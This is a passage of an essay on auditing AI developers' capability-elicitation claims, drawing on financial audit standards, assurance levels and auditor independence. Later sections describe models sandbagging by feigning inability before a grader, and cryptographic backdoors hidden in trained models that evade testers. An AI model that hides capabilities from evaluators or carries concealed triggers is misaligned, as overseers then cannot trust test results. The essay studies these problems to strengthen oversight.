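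ISA 540 also tells auditors to look for bias across choices that are each reasonable on their own. A developer could defend a plain scaffold as simple, a low token cap as cheap, a single attempt as standard practice, and counting refusals as failures as realistic. All four choices lower the score. An auditor can list every such judgement and note whether it raises or lowers the score. If a developer made eight of them with no preference for a low score, all eight would lower it only about once in 256 cases. But many choices that save money also lower the score, so the pattern is a reason to look harder, not proof of bad faith.

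The comparison with an independent estimate is less exact. A financial auditor might calculate that repairs will cost between €8 million and €12 million, and an estimate outside that range is probably wrong. Re-elicitation gives an auditor of elicitation only the bottom of the range, and she has to judge how much more the model might be able to do.

When a company has not taken the uncertainty seriously, ISA 540 requires the auditor to ask it to do more work first. If the company's response is inadequate, she develops her own estimate as far as practicable. The same order makes sense for elicitation, because the developer already has the model running and can try another scaffold more easily than she can.

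In financial audits, later events are the most persuasive evidence about an estimate. If a lawsuit settles in February for twice what the company recorded in December, the estimate was too low. The PCAOB warns that conditions may have changed in the meantime, and the longer the gap, the more likely this is. In AI, testing methods also change, so a better scaffold published in March can refute a rule-out claim from January without showing that the testers were careless.

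Later events can refute a rule-out claim but cannot confirm it, whereas the true cost of a lawsuit becomes known when the lawsuit ends. An auditor who reports before a model's release also has almost no later events to examine.

She can still examine the developer's earlier models. ISA 540 requires auditors to review how a company's past estimates turned out, but the review is not meant to fault judgements that were appropriate at the time. Reviewing past estimates is probably the easiest practice to borrow from finance. The table uses invented scores on one hacking test.

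| Earlier model | Developer's score | Best score anyone has since obtained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 31% | 9 points |
| B | 30% | 37% | 7 points |
| C | 38% | 52% | 14 points |

Suppose the new model scores 48% and the threshold is 60%. Adding the average past gap of 10 points would bring the score to 58%, just below the threshold, but adding the largest past gap would bring it above. The auditor should therefore ask for more work before giving a clean opinion. Small past gaps would be less reassuring in biology, because few outsiders try to raise those scores and some of their results stay secret.

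### How much checking is enough

Auditors plan their work around audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines three components, which auditors often multiply:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

| Component | In a financial audit | In an elicitation audit |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | The chance of a material error before any internal checks | The chance that the first round of testing falls materially short |
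| Control risk | The chance that the company's own checks miss the error | The chance that the developer's internal review misses the shortfall |
| Detection risk | The chance that the auditor misses it too | The same |

Suppose the inherent risk is 0.8, because the tasks are long and sensitive to the scaffold, and the control risk is 0.5. There is then a 40% chance that the published claim has a material shortfall behind it. To keep audit risk at 0.05, the auditor needs

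detection risk ≤ 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

Her work must therefore catch at least 87.5% of material shortfalls. She can divide it between two procedures, as PCAOB's *AS 2315* splits detection risk into two factors in financial audits.

| Chance that the methodology review misses a shortfall | Highest acceptable chance that re-elicitation misses it |
|---|---|
| 100% (no review) | 12.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
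| 25% | 50% |

An outside team that would expose only half of all weak elicitation efforts is not enough by itself, but adding a review that catches three-quarters of them is enough if the two tend to miss different ones.

The 5% target is the risk before the audit starts, but a reader who sees a clean opinion wants to know the chance that this claim is weak. If the auditor never criticises a sound effort, that chance is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.6), or about 7.7%.

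The PCAOB cautions that its model is not a complete mathematical formula, and the numbers are even less certain for AI. Financial auditors can draw on decades of corrected accounts when they judge inherent risk. Nobody has a comparable record for elicitation, so another competent auditor might instead estimate the control risk discussed above to be 0.9, which would lower the acceptable detection risk to about 0.07.

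Multiplying the risks also assumes that the developer and the auditor make unrelated mistakes, but they read the same papers and often use similar scaffolds. If a quarter of the shortfalls that the developer's review misses come from a technique that neither of them knows, the auditor's detection risk cannot fall below 25%, and audit risk cannot fall below 10%, however many hours she works.

The PCAOB's formula also leaves out the danger that the auditor picks a procedure that cannot find the error, treating that danger as negligible. Its standard gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts they owe according to a company's books. Their answers won't reveal debts the company never recorded. To find unrecorded bills that the company itself owes, the auditor has to look elsewhere, such as at payments the company made after the year ended.

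To check whether a capability score is understated, the auditor has to look outside the developer's tests, for example at public leaderboards. Reading more of the developer's failed transcripts won't show what an untried scaffold could do.

Some of the arithmetic of financial auditing also applies to elicitation. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who finds no faults in 60 items can accept that the fault rate is probably below 5%, which matches the earlier calculation for spurious failures in transcripts. An auditor testing a company's controls should ordinarily count an item she cannot examine as a fault, and an auditor of elicitation should do the same with a missing transcript.

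### A sample conclusion and a sample disclaimer

The following limited-assurance conclusion is for the invented claim about criminals attacking 20 simulated networks.

> We examined the company's claim, made on 1 October 2026, that a criminal group using the model through its paid interface has less than a 10% chance of breaking into any given one of 20 simulated corporate networks in 10 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each. Over six weeks we reviewed the company's methods, questioned four of its testers and read 60 failed transcripts, choosing three at random from each network. We also made 10 attempts at each network with a published scaffold that the company had not used, and none succeeded. We relied on the company's statements that its run register is complete and that it gave us the released version of the model. Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes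 us to believe that the company's elicitation fell materially short of the methods publicly known on 1 October 2026. We treat a shortfall as material if correcting it would raise the chance of a break-in on any network to 10% or more. This conclusion gives limited assurance. It does not cover attackers who can retrain the model, and it does not mean that the model is safe. It lapses on 1 April 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model or its tools, or if anyone shows that a new method breaks into these networks within the stated budget.

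The auditor's own 10 runs on each network are far too few for reasonable assurance. She would need the 285 failures per network calculated earlier, all with the strongest scaffold she could find. She would also have to check the register and the model version herself.

The expiry terms follow advice from Brundage and colleagues, who want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

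If the developer had withheld important records, the auditor might have written this instead.

> We agreed to examine the company's claim of 1 October 2026 about attacks on 20 simulated corporate networks. The company's run register lists 28,000 processor-hours, but its cloud provider metered 36,000. We asked the company on 12 October and 2 November to explain the difference and to give us the transcripts of interrupted attempts. It did neither. The missing hours are enough for about 2,000 more attempts. If the testers spent them on a stronger scaffold that succeeded, the claim could be false, and we have no other way to find out. We therefore express no conclusion on the claim or on the company's elicitation, and nobody should cite this report in support of either.

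A regulator should not treat a disclaimer as neutral, even though it does not accuse the company of anything. Otherwise, a developer with damaging records could withhold them and receive a disclaimer instead of an adverse opinion. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A regulator could likewise treat the capability as not ruled out.

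### Four levels of assurance for AI

In January 2026, Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a company's whole approach to safety and security. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor takes on trust | Elicitation checks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company tells her | A short document review and her own tests through an interface |
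| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the samples she sees are representative and the company is not actively deceiving her | Reproducing sampled tests, longer attempts to beat them, and checks for sandbagging |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Matching every test run to compute records, with free choice of what to examine |
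| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | The same, with proof that holds against a company determined to deceive |

The team recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It acknowledges that some professions would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. An auditor at that level can miss capabilities that require "sophisticated elicitation", which is a serious gap when examining a rule-out claim.

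AAL-2 closes only part of that gap. The auditor can catch a developer that reported only its most favourable results and confirm that it ran its tests as described, but repeating a weak test gives the same weak result. The levels mostly rank access and trust, so an auditor with complete access and a poor scaffold could still miss a dangerous capability. An opinion on elicitation should state the assurance level and what the auditor did to try to get a higher score than the developer did.

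AAL-3 is not yet feasible because it requires automatic monitoring of how a company trains and uses its models, and reliable records of all its computing. AAL-4 adds hardware that can prove what it ran, unannounced inspections, and several audit teams working independently. Enclaves and cryptographic proofs are still too slow or too limited to do this for the largest models. In January, the team thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon. The AAL-3 date now looks optimistic. An AAL-3 auditor may examine any system or decision, while OpenAI's current assessors cover only selected models and subjects.

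Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor's correct conclusion about one model can be wrong for the company as a whole. She might confirm good elicitation on the public model while staff use an internal version with more tools. Or the company might add a tool to the public model a week after she leaves. She therefore has to state the exact version and setup her opinion covers.

### No agreed rules to audit against

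Financial auditors compare a company's figures with accounting rules. Under ISA 540, they judge whether an estimate is reasonable "in the context of the applicable financial reporting framework". No comparable framework for elicitation sets out how many scaffolds a developer should try or when it may stop. Two competent auditors could therefore study the same tests and reach opposite opinions without either breaking a rule.

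This is the biggest weakness in the comparison, though auditors can partly fix it. If the developer files a claim before testing, the auditor has a definite result to check. To judge the effort behind that result, she could use a dated list of methods that a competent tester should have tried, which a standards body would update every few months. The IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* already covers assurance on matters other than financial statements and includes guidance on describing the criteria, so an auditor could use it as soon as there was an agreed list.

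The list should not limit what an auditor expects from a developer. IFAC distinguishes between accounting frameworks that require only compliance with specific rules and those that aim at fair presentation. Under a fair-presentation framework, a company may have to disclose more than the rules demand if its accounts would otherwise mislead. An audit under Illinois' law is a compliance audit. Fair presentation is the better aim for a rule-out claim, because a developer could try every method on the list and still know of another that worked better.

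Readers may also take an opinion to mean more than it does. IFAC points out that an opinion on accounts does not assure the company's future viability. An opinion on elicitation likewise concerns the effort behind a test, not whether the safeguards work or whether the company should release the model. People who see only the headline "independent auditors found no problem" will probably miss the difference, especially if the opinion gives only limited assurance. The developer should have to publish the whole conclusion whenever it mentions the audit.

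### When the client pays

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditor may hesitate to offend it. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such work and created the PCAOB. Congress also put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the fee.

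In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a different system in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. The team made several changes at once, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Elicitation auditors also make many judgements that are harder to recheck than simple pollution readings.

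The conflict could be worse in AI than in accounting because auditors, like embedded evaluators, have so few leading developers to work for. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and at AAL-3 they require someone other than the audited company to pay. A regulator could choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on large developers. The PCAOB already gets most of its funding from a similar levy on listed companies.

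Qualified people are also scarce. An elicitation auditor must be able to beat the developer's own testers, and developers want to hire people with those skills. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with specialist grades, and would let a lead auditor bring in subcontractors for fields such as biology. For elicitation, the accreditation exam should include a practical test, because knowing the rules about evidence doesn't ensure that someone can build a good scaffold.

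### How often financial auditors fall short

Financial auditors often give opinions without enough evidence, even though they have agreed rules, licences and more than a century of practice. PCAOB inspectors check for such opinions each year.

| Audits inspected | Share with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| Big Four firms, 2023 | 26% |
| Big Four firms, 2024 | 20% |
| Big Four firms, 2025 | 8% |
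| Grant Thornton, 2025 | 33% |
| BDO, 2025 | 34% |
| All inspected firms, 2024 | 39% |
| Audits of brokerage firms, 2025 | 66% |

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the company-audit figures for 2023 and 2025. It also reports that failure to test an estimate properly was among the most common faults at both BDO and Grant Thornton. The rate for all firms comes from the PCAOB, and the brokerage rate comes from Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

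These rates do not mean that the same share of accounts was wrong. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors pick most audits because they look risky, so the sample is not representative. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in eight of the 64 KPMG audits they reviewed, and had chosen all eight for their risk. The 12 audits they picked at random had none. No company corrected its accounts as a result of the inspection.

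The sharp fall at the Big Four may partly reflect a weaker inspector. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. The post admits that any explanation is speculative because the inspection process is confidential. EY, one of the four firms, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

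Enforcement has weakened too. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and its penalties halved to about $17.6 million.

### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The body would write its own standards so that it could keep up with the industry, but the government would have the final say over them. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audits.

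The PCAOB's recent history suggests that the overseer also needs funding and leadership that a new government cannot easily remove, and that it should publish how many findings it dropped or softened after an auditor objected. Outsiders could then tell better auditing from more lenient inspection.

An AI overseer could also test auditors by giving them models in which it has hidden capabilities, as researchers already do in sandbagging experiments, and counting how many of those capabilities they find. The PCAOB cannot check auditors this way. Its inspectors see only the auditor's papers and the company's public disclosures, so they often cannot say whether the accounts were wrong.

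This would give auditors a measured figure for detection risk. If an auditor found seven of ten hidden capabilities, her estimated detection risk would be 30%, far above the 12.5% in the example. With only ten trials, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the overseer would need many more trials to rank auditors fairly. The figure would also understate the risk of missing capabilities that the overseer does not know how to find.

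## Testing the argument that adequacy cannot be verified

An overseer can test auditors only with the kinds of hidden capability it already knows. A sceptic could turn this limit into an argument that outsiders cannot check elicitation at all:

1. A model's capability is the best result it could give under any possible method of elicitation.
2. Every test tries only some of those methods.
3. A test result is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability.
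4. No outsider can certify the ceiling, the highest result the model could give.
5. The judgment that the elicitation was good enough therefore stays with the developer.

Much of this is widely accepted, including by Barnett and Thiergart, though they conclude that regulators should demand more from developers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

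### Whose capability is it?

The argument starts from too broad a definition of capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. If every possible prompt counts, a model is capable of any task whose answer someone can write into the prompt. They propose instead that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", in a technical sense they define.

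Scaffolds raise the same problem. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had other models, most of them stronger, write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini on four benchmarks about what people believe and want. The best scaffold raised the model's average score from 0.49 to 0.91 without retraining. Most of the gains came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code, so it is hard to say that GPT-5.4-mini had the skill all along.

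A regulator doesn't need to settle whether the skill is the model's or the scaffold builder's, because the danger is the same if a criminal could build that scaffold. If he would have to know the answer already to build it, the model adds nothing. The useful measure is the best result that a specified actor could get with specified resources. That maximum is also unknown, but testers can ignore methods the actor could not use.

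### The logical version

Let M be the set of methods open to the actor, T the methods the testers tried, and s(m) the model's score with method m. Then

max s(m) over T ≤ max s(m) over M

The two sides are equal if the testers happened to try the best method, but they cannot know that they did, however much more testing they do.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a related result about the evaluator's limits. Suppose a grader cannot tell an expert's laboratory protocol from a good student's. A model that can tell them apart could behave as if it couldn't, and nothing in its answers would reveal the skill. A model cannot fake the ability to distinguish two inputs, because without that ability it must answer both in the same way, and a grader who can distinguish them will notice. Tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but not that it is unable to, unless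 the model cooperates. Trying harder with the same grader doesn't help, but a better grader might, or several graders who notice different things.

The proof assumes that the model knows how its evaluator perceives things, but does not show whether a real model could work out the right imitation. Because the proof treats a fine-tuned model as a new system, it is consistent with the sandbagging experiments in which retraining recovered hidden skills. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour must assume the model's cooperation. That seems right, and a developer should have to state this assumption and support it with other evidence, such as training records.

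### The historical version

New methods have often raised old models' scores. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study that gives Claude Sonnet 3.5 a score of 33% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. He also notes that this is why METR treats its estimates of the length of tasks models can complete as lower bounds.

The gains may shrink as models learn to organise their own work. Qian and colleagues found that scaffolds helped the weaker of their two target models more. But *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that scaffolding designed by people still helps GPT-5.6 Sol. In its experiments, a small change to an agent's prompt raised average scores in all four setups on ARC-AGI-3 and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark, but used more tokens. On a third benchmark, the effects were small and mixed.

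This record is a good reason to expect some gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for a particular model or whether closing it would put that model over the threshold.

Comparisons between models may remain valid longer than absolute scores. Starace describes work by Ndzomga (2026) with 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. But in Starace's own results, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked third of five models with the simplest scaffold and first with another.

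### The computational version

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide behaviour that no practical test will find. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, makes the model approve it.

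One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks each input for a hidden valid signature and changes its answer only if it finds one. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This construction works with any model, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who cannot look inside the model.

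In another construction, the trainer follows the agreed method exactly but tampers with its random numbers. The team proved, for two simple kinds of model, that this construction withstands full access to the weights and the training data. Neither kind is a large language model.

| Assumption in the proofs | How it applies to a rule-out claim |
|---|---|
| The trainer is dishonest | This does not describe a developer that merely tried too little |
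| The model is a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories | A hidden skill such as writing exploits is far more complex than a changed yes or no |
| Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer | Cryptographers rely on this but have not proved it |
| The tester has limited computing time | This is true of every auditor |
| The tester has only technical evidence | An auditor may also have emails, run records and witnesses |

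If no practical tester can find the trigger, a criminal without the key can't find it either. The danger comes from whoever holds the key, such as the developer, a dishonest employee or a thief. A criminal might elicit the hidden skill another way, such as by fine-tuning, but a tester with the same access could do the same. The team showed that signature-based backdoors can survive further training, so fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor.

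Later work has narrowed the problem. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a certain number of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise a backdoor's trigger, a defender with the same number can learn to recognise it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

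This is reassuring about outsiders who tamper with a company's training data, but much less so about the company itself, which can also control the weights and the random numbers. The defender also needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and an auditor facing a dishonest developer may have none.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. For example, if the correct answers follow a linear rule f, the user can learn f(x) by picking a random r, asking the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracting the second answer from the first. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. The defence depends on the correct answers having this sort of structure, which they probably lack for tasks such as writing an exploit.

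In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues also suggested requiring the trainer to prove it had run a standard training method with properly chosen random numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than honest training. The approach is also much harder to apply when the trainer supplies expertise as well as computers, as AI developers do.

These proofs show that inspecting a model may never rule out deliberate cheating by its developer. But a developer that used a plain scaffold and a small token budget cannot use the proofs as an excuse, because an auditor can find both in the records.

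### The institutional version

The claim that only the developer has the staff, computing power and access to judge whether elicitation was adequate is partly true. Few regulators employ people who can build a good scaffold, and outsiders can fine-tune a secret model only if its developer lets them. But small outside teams have beaten developers' published scores, and even long hacking attempts cost little to run. Governments also know things that developers don't. Barnett and Thiergart point out that information about the most capable state attackers is classified, so a developer has to guess whether its tests match what those attackers can do.

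The argument from access is circular, because the developer controls access and the law could change that. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) similarly criticises AI safety frameworks because they let the developer select the risks, set the thresholds and judge its own safeguards, and so decide for society which dangers are tolerable.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Any developer that picks its own auditor will still have a conflict of interest.

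### Judging effort without knowing the ceiling

No safe maker can prove that a safe will never be broken into. The American testing company UL instead rates safes by how long they withstand skilled testers with specified tools, and a TL-30 label means 30 minutes of working time. An insurer can use that rating without knowing what an unlimited attacker could do. A rule-out claim that states an actor and a budget can be used in the same way. The comparison is weaker for models with public weights, because attackers have nearly the same advantages as the testers. It fails for a model acting on its own, because there is no attacker whose budget the testers could match.

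Outsiders can show that an effort was careless without knowing what a perfect one would look like, just as financial auditors judge estimates before anyone knows the true figure. In 1928, two American tugboats without working radio receivers missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but an appeals court held the owners liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. *Operational Agency* (2026) draws on this precedent to argue that AI developers have a duty to act on their safety logs and risk assessments, whatever the industry's custom. It supports a "reasonable AI developer" standard, based on the care a prudent expert would take.

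The court did not have to describe the best possible tugboat. Similarly, an auditor doesn't need to know which scaffold is best to criticise a developer for ignoring a free one that had doubled the scores of similar models. Stelling and colleagues already grade companies' reasoning about effort. They gave one framework 50% because it listed sensible elicitation methods but did not show that these would match a real attacker's. However, a developer that was careful but wrong would still meet a negligence standard, and courts usually apply that standard only after harm has occurred.

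Outsiders can also judge a developer by whether later discoveries contradict its claims. McCaslin and colleagues want each report to state what would falsify its conclusions, whether the developer registered those conditions in advance, and how well it expects models to perform in the near future. Outsiders could then count how many claims fail. If a developer makes 20 rule-out claims, each with 95% confidence, about one should fail. If the claims are independent, five or more would fail only about once in 400 such sets, so five failures would be strong evidence of overconfidence. In practice, the claims may not be independent, because one weak scaffold could undermine several at once.

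Keeping score works only if people continue to test old models, and the result may come too late. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, while patients kept taking it.

### Why "unverifiable" does not mean "discretionary"

The developer can't verify a model's maximum capability either. Its engineers also try a limited number of methods, rely on imperfect graders and may miss sandbagging. If uncertainty disqualified outsiders from judging whether elicitation was adequate, it would disqualify the developer too. Someone still has to make that judgment under uncertainty, and the law can specify who.

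The sceptic's conclusion accurately describes places where the law sets no standard for elicitation. In California, for example, a developer largely decides what elicitation is adequate, as long as it follows its own policy and does not mislead the public. The conclusion is also reasonable for choices that competent testers disagree about, such as which of two good scaffolds to try first.

### What should happen when the evidence is poor

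| Rule | Effect of poor evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's discretion | The developer decides | Missed dangers, because a low score saves the developer trouble |
| Burden of proof on the developer | The rule-out claim fails | Delay, or a standard that nobody can meet |
| Safety margin | A score near the threshold counts as above it | False alarms |
| Presumption of capability | The developer must apply the safeguards | Restrictions on harmless models |
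| Halt | Development stops | Lost benefits, and competitors who carry on |

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers should bear the burden of proof. It cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case, which reasoned that the party creating a threat may hold most of the information about it, as an AI developer does with its test records. But the paper would keep AI products off the market until their potential harms are "fully understood". No developer could meet that standard, because nobody can certify the upper limit of a model's capabilities. A workable rule would require the developer to prove that it made a specified effort and that the results leave an adequate margin.

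Someone also has to be able to assess the proof. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours making developers demonstrate safety in advance, but says governments will have to build the capacity to evaluate the developers' claims.

US senators discussed a similar rule in September 2026. Reuters reported that they might let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The government could also block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge such a decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Later that month, Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

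Congress now has three other proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so poor evidence would probably count against the developer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own draft, by contrast, would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Poor elicitation would make such a risk harder to establish, so it would probably benefit the developer.

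Whether a safety margin is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with restricting a harmless one. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Without a margin, it misses four of the dangerous models and restricts no harmless ones. Adding the margin reduces the misses to one but restricts 15 harmless models. The margin is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than five times as bad as restricting a harmless one. Most people would probably accept that trade for biological weapons, but perhaps not for a minor hacking skill.

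Presuming that a model is capable removes the developer's advantage in withholding records. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it kept its High biology safeguards on GPT-6 Astra without settling whether the model needed them. Much of the burden falls on legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the model refuses to answer. Developers should be able to rebut the presumption with evidence, because otherwise they would have little reason to test well.

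Halting development is the most severe option. Barnett and Thiergart propose it if tests show a sufficiently high probability of danger, or if a developer fails to list and adequately justify the assumptions behind its tests. They argue that blocking a release could come too late, because a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe during training or while only the company was using it.

Barnett and Thiergart's standard would be very hard to meet. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability", and they name three for tests of existing models and seven for forecasts about future ones. If each of the ten had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true would be only about 60%. Even at 99% each, it would be about 90%. They think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, so a regulator that applied the standard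 strictly would probably have to stop work on the most advanced models now.

Some people would welcome a halt, but it would delay useful medicines and software as well as dangerous models, and developers in other countries might continue. Regulators could also accept weak justifications to avoid imposing such a severe penalty. A halt is easiest to defend when a model seems nearly able to cause a catastrophe by itself and its developer cannot produce better evidence.

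### The case for leaving the decision to developers

Developers usually know their models best, and they can adopt a new method within days. A regulator's list of required methods may be out of date before it takes effect, and engineers working through it have less time to test what worries them most. Officials also have their own incentives, since the public will blame them for a disaster but seldom for a useful model that never appeared. A government with the power to block models could use it against a company it dislikes. The cost of proving safety would also burden small developers most.

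These are good reasons to let developers choose how they elicit capabilities, but weaker reasons to let them decide whether their own evidence is good enough. A developer gains from a low score and would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. The law could leave the methods to the developer and have a regulator judge the evidence, with a rule for poor evidence that everyone knows before testing starts. The developer should be able to appeal, and restrictions should expire unless the regulator renews them.
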